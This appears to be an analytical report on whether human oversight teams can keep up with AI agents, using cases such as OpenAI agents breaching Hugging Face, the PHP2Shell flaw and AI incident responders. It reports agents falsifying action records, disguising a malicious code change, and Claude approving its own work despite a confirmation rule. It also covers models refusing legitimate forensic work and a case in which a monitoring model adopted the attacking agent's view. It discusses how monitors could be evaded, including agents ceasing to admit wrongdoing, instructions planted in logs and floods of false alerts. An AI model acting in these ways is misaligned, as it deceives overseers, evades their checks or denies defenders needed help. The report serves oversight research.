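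OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is far longer than the new rules allow for a pause, and it would have been enough time even at the pace of 19 July. If the estimate is right and staff had acted on the page, they would probably have prevented the intrusion.

But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. For its reviews of past activity, it had deliberately made its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. It does not make clear how much the monitoring behind the estimate benefited from those improvements. A monitor adjusted to recognise one attack should do well when tested on that attack but may be less effective against the next.

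The estimate also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 30,000 and the monitor wrongly paged staff about one in every thousand, staff would have received 30 false pages along with the real ones. At 20 minutes each, disproving them would take ten hours. Detecting the attack a day early would be much less useful if the alert arrived among that many false ones. OpenAI could measure the false alarms by running the same monitor over several ordinary weeks and publishing the number of pages.

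Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July were very interested in falsifying the records of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. The agents often wrote plainly that their actions were out of bounds. Monitoring that depends partly on such admissions would be less effective if future agents learned not to make them.

Finally, paging staff earlier helps only if they respond differently. OpenAI had an accurate alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but its staff investigated and advised against stopping. OpenAI estimated when the software would have paged them, but not what they would have done next.

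OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several other ways the company evaluates its monitoring, including simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. These can reveal weaknesses that a replay of the July incident would miss. The responders need testing too, and OpenAI could run an unannounced drill early on a Sunday morning, using an alert as ambiguous as the one on 27 June, and record whether the people on duty pause the test within half an hour.

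## Security teams facing AI-assisted attacks and reports in 2026

OpenAI's responders had to decide whether agents scanning a network were doing anything wrong, but people who defend companies against hackers know they have opponents who choose when to strike. Kirtley (2026), in *IBM cyber response chief*, recalls missing birthdays and holiday celebrations because hackers like to step up their activity at weekends and on holidays. Computer security is therefore the clearest large case of adversarial load. The load was unusually heavy in autumn 2026 because AI had made it easier to attack companies and to report software flaws, real or not.

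### One flaw, several kinds of work

Suppose a researcher reports a security flaw in a widely used program. The program's maintainers reproduce the flaw and write a patch. Every company that uses the program must then find where it runs and install the patch. Attackers study the patch to learn what it fixed, and their attacks set off alerts at companies that have not installed it yet. At a small company, the same two or three engineers install patches, read alerts and investigate break-ins, so time spent on one task delays the others.

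Large companies have specialists for each task but reassign them when incidents surge. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks pulled employees off other projects in October to help customers whose systems attackers had breached.

Companies' own use of AI also creates alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in security operations centres rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise. A team that had 100 such alerts in February would have had 785 in June, of which about 46 would have been real risks. These alerts may have been a small part of the total in February, so the percentage doesn't measure how much the whole workload grew.

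### Reports that take longer to check than to write

A small group of volunteers and contractors handles reports of security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and 14 October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports. The closed reports did not describe a vulnerability, duplicated an earlier report, or described a problem the team could not reproduce.

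The 106 closed reports average about one a day over those 15 weeks. A sender using AI may have needed only minutes to produce each one, but before closing it, someone had to read it, try to reproduce the problem and compare it with the team's policy. Daubois says that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. If each report took six hours, the 106 would have taken 636 hours, enough to occupy one person full-time for the whole period.

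Some closed reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing, so the work was not all wasted. Daubois does not say how many of the 106 came from AI tools. The team has a backlog of unknown size, so its figures don't show whether it is catching up.

Shared services can pass one project's overload on to others. GitHub, which hosts software code, reviews security advisories for many projects, and some advisories now wait weeks. PHP avoids this delay because it issues its own official identifiers for vulnerabilities.

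The PHP team accepts reports written with AI only if the sender has reproduced the problem. This rule moves some of the work back to the sender. The team also uses AI to group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every final decision.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One involved PHP's memory limit. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

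The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces this flaw to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing another problem. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, and other problems had clearer consequences. The security team developed several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on which fix to use, and the few developers who knew that part of PHP well had many other duties. Work on a fix stalled and restarted over months.

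In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) writes that officials took no action in 2024, but that claim overlooks these attempts. The foundation blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. The trouble began well before the recent flood of AI-written reports, so they were not the original cause. The team has since started to allow majority decisions.

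AI tools helped show how serious the flaw was. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. Fixing the flaw became the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

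The participants planned to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' identifiers began circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept spreading after Calif deleted the original. Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, published software containing it. Attackers could then study the patch while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

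The foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because it was still packaging the fix. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a scheduled release time of 14:00 UTC on 21 October, about 23 hours after the identifiers began to circulate.

Booth and Down (2026) reported in *Flaw in PHP computer language leads to shutdown of websites around world* that some organisations took their sites offline as a precaution. The Wikimedia Foundation disconnected several systems until it could patch them safely, so some people temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia. Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, lists the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre among those whose sites went offline that day. Wikimedia marked its maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia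 Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). That was about ten and a half hours after the scheduled release.

Observers saw the first attempts on 17 October, days before the patches came out, and mass activity soon after the patches' release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch research group's monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, including more than 5,100 in a single hour that morning.

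Attempted attacks do not always succeed, however. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoy servers set up to be easy to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation by the afternoon of 26 October. That may have changed by 4 November, when Ferreira (2026) wrote in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* of an exploit that "ravages servers".

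### What bought time

Defenders had ten weeks to work in secret between Calif's report and the leak. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says this period protected many servers because the largest web hosts could get the patch before the public release. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model in some ways but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". Both judgements are fair, since the leak shortened the planned period only slightly but came when most PHP users still had no patch.

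Shutting down websites also gave staff more time to patch, because attackers cannot reach a server that is offline. Wikimedia made a sacrifice decision of the kind that Knight Capital never made and Waymo made only after its cars had blocked streets. The decision was probably easier for Wikimedia, which had a public warning and a known release time. Several governments' security agencies had also advised organisations to consider going offline if they could not patch immediately.

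Temporary changes to PHP's settings were less certain to help. Tsai quotes one developer who suggested blocking certain uploads and turning off upload progress tracking. A PHP core developer replied that patching was the only real protection.

The difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered most in the first week. Security specialist Adrian Sanabria judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Calif and the security firm Trail of Bits had working exploits but did not release them. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the official patch. Not all of these systems were necessarily vulnerable, but a reliable public exploit would have had many potential targets, no matter how quickly Wikimedia and the large hosts acted.

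In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The limited damage by late October is a poor basis for judging the shutdowns, because on 21 October a website's managers knew that attacks had begun and that Calif's exploit worked, but not whether attackers would soon have a working exploit of their own.

The extra work continued after the emergency. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a related flaw would not get an emergency patch. This was apparently the flaw covered in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). That flaw became public two days after the October patches, and a fix was due on 19 November. The wait spared website staff another emergency but left a publicly known flaw open for almost four weeks.

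The November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another way to carry out a similar attack.

### How overloaded were the defenders?

Journalists called the month "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, uses the name for incidents as different as the PHP flaws and AI agents departing from their instructions. No single count measures the whole surge. The decoy servers measured attack traffic, which can rise enormously without adding to anyone's work if software blocks it.

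Most of the evidence about people comes from interviews. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that demand had risen by double digits in six weeks, and that some investigations one consultant could once have handled now needed five to twenty people. The increase in people per case may matter more than the increase in cases. Suppose a team has 100 cases that need one consultant each, and the number of cases rises by 10%. If a tenth of the 110 cases now need five people, the team needs 154 consultants instead of 100.

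Bettencourt also said that the company's subcontractors were at full capacity. A reserve contract with an outside firm helps much less when the same surge overloads that firm too.

False alarms also took up time. Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin told Sabin that her team had spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Experts made mistakes under the same conditions. On 23 October Palo Alto Networks' research unit linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm the connection.

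These interviews are credible accounts of a bad month, but the people interviewed gave no figures for hours worked, backlogs or missed attacks. Several of them also work for companies that sell security services and benefit if customers think demand is high.

Surveys provide little evidence about the autumn. Kirtley, who works for IBM, cites company research in which AI-enabled attacks rose 56% in a year. Kirtley also writes that 67% of incident responders experienced daily stress or anxiety and 68% regularly dealt with two or more attacks at once. Those two figures come from a 2022 study, so they show that responders were under strain before the latest AI models existed.

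The surge also has explanations other than AI. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes experts who link the surge to new models and describe hackers as "AI agent babysitters". But one consultant told Sabin that he was already swamped before the PHP emergency because ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's systems and demand payment, had returned from their usual summer lull.

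There is better evidence that attacks can move faster than people can respond. Knutsson (2026), in *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears*, reports that Microsoft documented attackers who gained access to cloud systems in under three hours. OpenAI's responders took more than five hours on 19 July to begin stopping the tests. SC Media UK's *How AI Changes Incident Response* describes another attack, in which a person gave an AI agent a target and left it to work. The agent broke in, stole credentials, destroyed a database and wrote the ransom note. The article also cites a survey in which 71% of organisations had never held an exercise for an AI incident.

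### Flooding reviewers on purpose

The October interviews describe exhausted defenders, but they do not show that attackers were trying to exhaust them. Much of the extra work came from worried customers and from people who wanted to help, such as researchers who sent in mistaken reports. Still, an attacker could exploit the fact that reports take less work to write than to check.

Suppose a team examines five alerts an hour in order of arrival, and an attacker needs eight hours to steal a database. The theft will set off one alert. The attacker can keep the team busy for those eight hours by triggering 40 convincing false alerts just beforehand. If the team examined alerts in random order instead, it would almost certainly reach the real one in time. The table compares the two methods, assuming no other alerts arrive.

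| False alerts | Wait for the real alert, in order of arrival | Chance of reaching it within eight hours, in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 hours | 98% |
| 100 | 20 hours | 40% |
| 400 | 80 hours | 10% |

Examining alerts in random order forces the attacker to use more resources but doesn't stop the attack, and it leaves some genuine alerts waiting a very long time. Examining the most serious-looking alerts first would usually be better, but an attacker who knows how the team judges seriousness can make false alerts look serious.

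A false report takes the same time to check whoever sends it, but the sender's intent still matters. A well-meaning researcher who reads PHP's instructions will test a report before sending it, while someone who wants to waste the team's time can use them to learn what a convincing report looks like.

### Faster discovery and slower repair

AI also helps defenders, as PHP2Shell shows. Calif's AI-assisted audit took 12 days to find an attack that had eluded PHP's own team since 2024. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the known dates support the claim, since the first observed attack attempts came 67 days after Calif's report. Whittaker notes that the early attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

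The later steps were much slower. The patches came out 71 days after Calif's report, and the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive them. AI greatly shortened the search, but people still had to agree on a fix, test it, coordinate its release and install it. If AI doubles the number of real flaws researchers find and the rest of the process gets no faster, defenders have more work and a longer list of known, unpatched flaws.

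This problem may be temporary. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and each successful repair removes one that attackers could have found. Some defenders told Sabin they expected the current battle to last 12 to 18 months. The incomplete PHP2Shell fix is a reason for caution, because hurried repairs can create more work.

In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes experts who think established security controls can largely contain hacking by AI agents. They may be right, but people have to apply those controls, and many of those people were already busy in October.

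### From outside attackers to misbehaving agents

An oversight team has more control over the source of its workload than a security team does. PHP's maintainers cannot stop strangers from sending reports, and Wikimedia could disconnect only its own servers. A company can pause its own agents or limit each one to three open requests, so that no single agent can fill the queue. The limit would be much less useful in a surge caused by a shared flaw, because 200 affected agents could still have 600 open requests.

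An agent that floods reviewers as a side effect is easier to handle than an attacker who does it deliberately. Its requests will often look alike, so software can group them, and it won't deliberately send them when few reviewers are working. But an agent might exhaust reviewers systematically without intending to. If developers train it with rewards for completing tasks, and tired reviewers approve a request on the tenth attempt that they refused on the first, the agent could learn to keep asking. This would put much the same pressure on reviewers as a deliberate attack, so the team should check whether repeated requests succeed more often than first ones.

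Repairing agents should also be easier than patching PHP, which runs on millions of servers with different owners, many of whom will never install the patch. A company that controls all its agents can change a permission on every agent within minutes. However, a mistaken change would spread just as quickly. Testing the change on a few agents first would limit the damage, but if the flaw is serious, the team should pause the others during the test.

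## Using AI systems as first responders

PHP's security team used AI to group similar reports, but people still made every final decision. Some engineers want to go further and let AI systems handle incidents from start to finish, calling a person only when they get stuck. If this works, the number of incidents a team can handle will no longer depend mainly on how many people are available.

### Tane's case for agents on call

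Sensitive alert thresholds catch problems early but also wake engineers unnecessarily, so companies set higher thresholds and find out about problems later. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that it no longer makes sense to limit alerts this way, because AI agents can now do most of what an engineer does after a page. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

In Tane's design, thousands of lightweight automatic checks look for problems. An agent closes the false alarms and records its reasons. It investigates the rest by testing several explanations at once, then runs an existing repair or writes a code change for an engineer to approve. It pages a person only for problems it cannot solve, and includes the evidence it has collected. Because agents can review many more alerts than people could, the team can also watch much weaker signals, such as a 3% rise in response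 times.

Tane suggests starting with the alert that engineers most often dismiss unread. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access posts its assessment before anyone looks, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. This is safe but a weak test, because if the alert fires 100 times and only two of those alerts are real, an agent that dismisses everything will agree with the engineers 98 times. The team should also replay old incidents in which something was badly wrong.

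Agents' capacity to analyse incidents is limited too. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model credits in the six days of their OpenAI investigation, and OpenAI raised their rate limit tenfold so that they could analyse the data efficiently. Their agents then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, or more than 55 pages per researcher per day. The researchers were now short of time to read the agents' reports, rather than the records themselves.

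### Hochstein's reply

Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, expects AI responders to fix many incidents, but worries in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) about the ones they can't fix. An AI responder is a control system because it observes another system and acts to keep it healthy. Under Ashby's law, a controller must become more complex to handle a wider range of situations. An agent that can respond to almost any incident is therefore very complex, and people will struggle to predict what it does.

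Hochstein imagines an agent that attempts a repair, makes the problem worse and tries again. When people step in, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes. Tane assumes the agent would have paged somebody before this point. The two disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that it can't fix a problem.

Telling an AI system to ask a person first does not guarantee that it will. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed describes a developer who told Claude to get confirmation before changing some text. Claude gave the job to another agent and then approved the result itself. Reed coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime and collects such stories from colleagues elsewhere.

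Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but another of Reed's stories comes close to it. A team was running a service in both Java and Go versions, and the Go version failed to label some data. The responders knew little Go, so they had an AI system translate the missing code from the Java version. The translation came without tests, and they found it hard to review. It caused a second incident, and Reed thinks it probably made the response two to three times as long, though this can't be proved. People chose to install the code, so the case doesn't involve an agent acting alone, but it was dangerous because nobody on duty could judge the repair. Reed says the coordinator would probably have found someone who knew Go if the team had mentioned that it was using AI.

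Google already has a first responder of the kind Tane wants. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report that Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. It repairs minor ones by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It cannot change Google's systems directly, so it sends each proposed repair to separate software, which simulates the change, checks for conflicting actions and requires human approval if the risk seems unusually high.

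Engineers can press a "Red Button" that pauses all the agents' current actions and blocks new ones. Pressing it would end the struggle Hochstein imagines but would not reverse changes already made, and somebody has to decide to do it. Knight Capital's staff faced a similar decision while their own repair was spreading the fault. A simple automatic rule would help. For example, after two failed repairs, the responder could lose its permission to change anything and have to page a person.

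### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which Reed's talk summarises, covered lost practice but also argued that a more advanced control system can make its human operators more important, because automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the tasks it cannot do. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* calls this the "Leftover Principle". Operators also have not been following events when they have to step in.

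A hypothetical team spends 70 hours a month on incidents, handling 90 routine ones that take 20 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take four hours each. If an AI responder takes over all the routine incidents, the number that reach people falls by 90%, but their work falls by only 43%, to 40 hours. If people then take 50% longer on each hard incident because they lack practice and context, the total rises to 60 hours. If they take more than 75% longer, the team has more work than before it introduced the responder.

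Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they gained by doing the work manually, and that their successors will lack those skills. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie worries that junior engineers will no longer learn from easy incidents and that senior engineers will have less reason to prevent incidents that no longer wake them.

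Google's engineers, by contrast, call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially and want people to design safety limits and review the agents' work instead. But AI Operator still escalates to a person when it cannot find the cause of an incident, so somebody at Google needs those skills. Preserving them may not take much time. Handling one in ten routine incidents themselves would take the hypothetical team's engineers three hours a month. This practice would not prepare them for rare failures, for which InfoQ recommends simulations and other drills.

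Automation can also lead to decompensation. In Reed's example, an autopilot corrects for a faulty rudder until it reaches its limit and switches off, at which point the aircraft suddenly swerves. An AI responder could cause a similar collapse by restarting a failing service more and more often while users notice nothing. An oversight team should therefore track how many repairs its responder makes, as well as how many incidents remain open.

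### How accurate and how fast are AI responders?

Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because the tests and models differ. Budichenko, in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, cites a test on 335 real failures in which the best agent found the cause 11% of the time, but that agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long overtaken. In 2025 the database company ClickHouse tried five models, including GPT-5, on monitoring data and concluded that autonomous diagnosis was "not there yet" (InfoQ, 2025).

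*Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults in two simulated online services. The best results were 78% on one service and 68% on the other. In 33% of cases on one service and 29% on the other, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it. Tane wants engineers to receive a diagnosis with the evidence attached, but in these cases an engineer would have to finish the investigation to find out that the agent was right.

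Models can also mistake a symptom for a cause. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users could not upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model identified that uploads were failing but blamed an unspecified "backend service, API, or database". Scoring methods that count shared words can reward such answers. The models in this test worked from incident reports with little other evidence, so a responder that can query live systems may do better.

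Palcuie reports the same mix of strengths and weaknesses at Anthropic. One New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a rise in server errors and found that the failing requests each contained 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 that somebody seemed to have created automatically. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported a software bug and missed the fraud.

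Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed another kind of incident. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. If they lose these results, they have to redo the work, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graph doubles just as errors appear. Claude concluded that demand had risen and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times and thinks a new colleague would have believed Claude.

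Evidence on speed is more favourable, though it comes from companies that sell AI. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to stop an incident's effects by 10%. Google also says AI-generated dashboards cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support, but it doesn't describe the comparison, and those incidents may be easier. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis of failures in the company's software-building system a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It doesn't report what share of these analyses were right or how long people used to take.

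Even a 10% reduction in work can matter to a team near saturation. In the queue example from the San Francisco blackout, a worker could complete 20 requests an hour and received 18, and people waited an average of 30 minutes from making a request to having it completed. If each request took 10% less work, that average would fall to 14 minutes. However, Google measured how long incidents lasted, not how long engineers worked on them, and their working time may have fallen by less.

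Wrong AI advice can hurt performance more than right advice helps it. Reed describes a study of nurses, co-written by David Woods, in which AI predictions improved performance by 53% to 67% when they were most accurate and worsened it by 96% to 120% when they were most misleading. When the AI was misleading, the nurses did better if it showed them only an explanation, without a recommendation. One of Google's tools partly follows this approach. It spends about two minutes gathering facts about an alert and may suggest possible causes, but it links its findings to the original data so that engineers can check them.

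### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face used AI to detect OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and work out what they had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security signals and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' early probes each looked too minor to escalate. This supports Tane's argument for having agents watch weak signals.

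However, detection helps only if someone responds. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Afterward, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened.

The company then had to analyse a log of about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. One person spending 30 seconds on each would have needed about 147 hours to read them. The staff first gave the material to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models "refused a large part of that work". The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

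Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the analysis also did not send the stolen credentials in the log anywhere else.

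Hugging Face claimed only that AI made the forensic work faster, and the consultancy LRQA points out that there is no evidence that traditional methods would have failed. The company gave no error rate, so the accuracy of the analysis is harder to judge. The evidence was also unusually confusing. SANS reports that the agents had scattered test code that looked just like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which avoided the need to diagnose every suspicious file. Similarly, Knight could have switched off its order router without understanding Power Peg.

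### Arranging access before an emergency

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It did not disclose how much time it lost to the refusals, but responders should not have to compare models and find hardware during an intrusion. A model that works well on ordinary logs may still refuse or misread attack code, so the team should test it on records from an old intrusion and check its answers against what investigators already know.

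Companies can also apply for looser restrictions on commercial models. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* recommends Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, under which models refuse less of approved defenders' work. It adds that some attackers now put text in their malware to provoke refusals. Even Wijk and colleagues, who were working inside OpenAI at its invitation, had trouble with the filters on its models until the company gave them a version without filters.

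SANS's article, written by a co-author of an industry post-mortem on the attack, warns against relying on a process for granting exceptions and prefers a tested model. This is sensible, because a company with permission to use a commercial model can still lose access to it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack*, US export controls had taken Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June. But a company need not rely only on its own model. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, teaches investigators to use local models but still recommends commercial ones where they suit the job better.

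### When the responder shares the agent's faults

An AI responder is least useful if it fails along with the system it looks after. Part of Palcuie's job is to repair Claude when it is down, without Claude's help. If an oversight team's agents and responder both depend on the same company's model, an outage that stops the agents would also stop the responder.

Even a running responder may overlook a fault because it makes the same assumptions as the agent. Budichenko warns that an attacker can plant instructions in a log and wait for an AI responder to read and obey them. If a working agent has already obeyed such an instruction, a responder based on the same model may well do the same when it reads that agent's records.

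Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which Sol had taken part. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that analysed this incident did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent thought the first might even have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

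The researchers could not rule out that Sol had misled them, but they judged that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Their experience is only suggestive evidence of shared failure, because they did not run the same analysis with another company's model. Some of Sol's errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, could have come from any model.

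An invented example shows why resemblance matters. Suppose that an agent checks its own work and fails to recognise 10% of its harmful actions, and that a responder also misses 10%. Harm goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If each has a miss rate of *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means the two always miss the same actions. The table's last column gives the miss rate at which an unrelated responder with independent misses would do equally well.

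| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful actions | Miss rate of an equally good unrelated responder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a team would do better with an unrelated responder that missed half of all harmful actions than with a similar one that missed only a tenth. Adding more copies of the same model may not help much. If 50 of the 1,000 actions fall into a blind spot that all copies share, at least those 50 will get through no matter how many copies check them.

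People's misses are also partly correlated with a model's. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. At their overall blocking rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the check to recognise as dangerous.

A team can estimate the correlation between the agent's misses and the responder's by planting known faults. If each misses 20 of 200 planted faults, both would miss about two of the same faults if their misses were independent, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. The test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, so the agent and the responder may share a blind spot for other faults even if the overlap is low.

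Google requires the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that tests or reviews it. This stops the reviewer from picking up the coding agent's reasoning, but if both run on the same model, they may still miss the same errors. Using a model from another developer should reduce that risk, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Hugging Face ended up using another developer's model by accident. It chose GLM-5.2 because that model would do the work, before it knew that OpenAI's models had attacked the company.

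## Which organisational designs keep margin

AI responders can help a team handle more incidents, but a team can also lose control by running out of something other than working hours. The table shows what ran out first in seven cases.

| Case | Kind of load | What ran out first | Earliest visible sign | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in the San Francisco blackout | Numerous | Remote staff free to answer cars | A robotaxi in a fire crew's way at 2:20 pm | Suspending the service and recovering the cars |
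| Emergency care | Numerous | Beds (hospital) and accurate vehicle records (London) | Admitted patients in the hallway; months of manual corrections | Possibly treating only life-threatening illness (hospital); a semi-manual method and more call staff (London) |
| Milford Haven refinery | Numerous | The operators' understanding of the plant | A column that filled but did not drain, hours earlier | Nothing, before the explosion |
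| Knight Capital | Fast | Time to find the fault | Warning emails from 8:01 am | Cutting the order router off from the market |
| Approval requests | Numerous | Attention for each request | Testers blocking fewer dangerous commands as a session went on | An automatic check that replaced most requests |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Adversarial | Shared knowledge of what the agents were doing | An agent on a message board in late May | Stopping the tests, then shutting down the models |
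| Security teams and PHP2Shell | Adversarial and numerous | Time of the few developers who knew the code | First signs of the flaw in 2024 | Emergency patches, with some sites offline until staff installed them |

Waymo and PHP ran short of people. In most of the other cases something else failed first, so extra staff would have helped less. The early signs are less useful than they look, because investigators searched for them knowing how each event ended, and the same signs may appear on many days when nothing goes wrong.

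Six organisational designs could preserve some margin. No study appears to have tested them against each other, so the ratings below are judgements based on these cases and on practice in other industries.

| Design | Fast failures | Numerous failures | Adversarial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying deployment to response capacity | Weak, because one agent can do the damage | Strong | Partial, because it does not limit outside attackers |
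| Stop by default | Strong if the trigger works | Strong, because unreviewed work waits | Mixed, because an attacker can cause stops |
| Filtering and grouping | Weak unless it triggers a stop | Strong against duplicates | Weak alone, because an attacker can imitate harmless alerts |
| Reserve staff and mutual aid | Weak, because people arrive too late | Strong if the surge spares the helpers | Useful for long investigations |
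| Decision rights at the front line | Saves the wait for permission | Removes a queue for one manager | Useful at night and at weekends |
| Measuring margin and running exercises | Shows how long a stop really takes | Gives early warning | Finds the weaknesses that testers think of |

### Tying deployment to response capacity

Air traffic control has long matched demand to the people who handle it. A small team of controllers watches each sector, or block of airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets an aircraft count for every sector, and traffic managers must consider acting when traffic exceeds it. In the FAA's order *Facility Operation and Administration*, the starting value depends on how long an aircraft usually stays in the sector. It is 5 aircraft for three minutes, 10 for six and 15 for nine, with a maximum of 18.

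These values match a simple calculation. If each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's attention, the controller can accept one every 0.6 minutes. By Little's law, if each aircraft stays *T* minutes, the number in the sector is

N = T/0.6

For nine minutes, that is 15 aircraft.

When forecast traffic exceeds the limit, managers can reroute aircraft, space them further apart or hold them on the ground. An aircraft waiting at the gate burns little or no fuel and needs almost no attention from controllers, unlike one circling in the air. The FAA also cuts traffic when it is short of controllers. To keep margin during a federal government shutdown in November 2025, it ordered airlines to reduce flights at 40 busy airports, and passengers had their flights cancelled. The cuts began at 4%, reached 6% and ended after about ten days.

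An oversight team could hold back agents that have not started yet, as air traffic control holds aircraft at the gate. A team of six that can handle about 29 alerts an hour can watch 1,160 agents if each causes one alert every 40 hours, but only 58 if a shared fault makes half of them raise an alert in the same hour. A permanent cap of 58 would leave most of the team's capacity unused on ordinary days. With flow control, the team could run more agents on those days and refuse to start new ones as soon as alerts climb.

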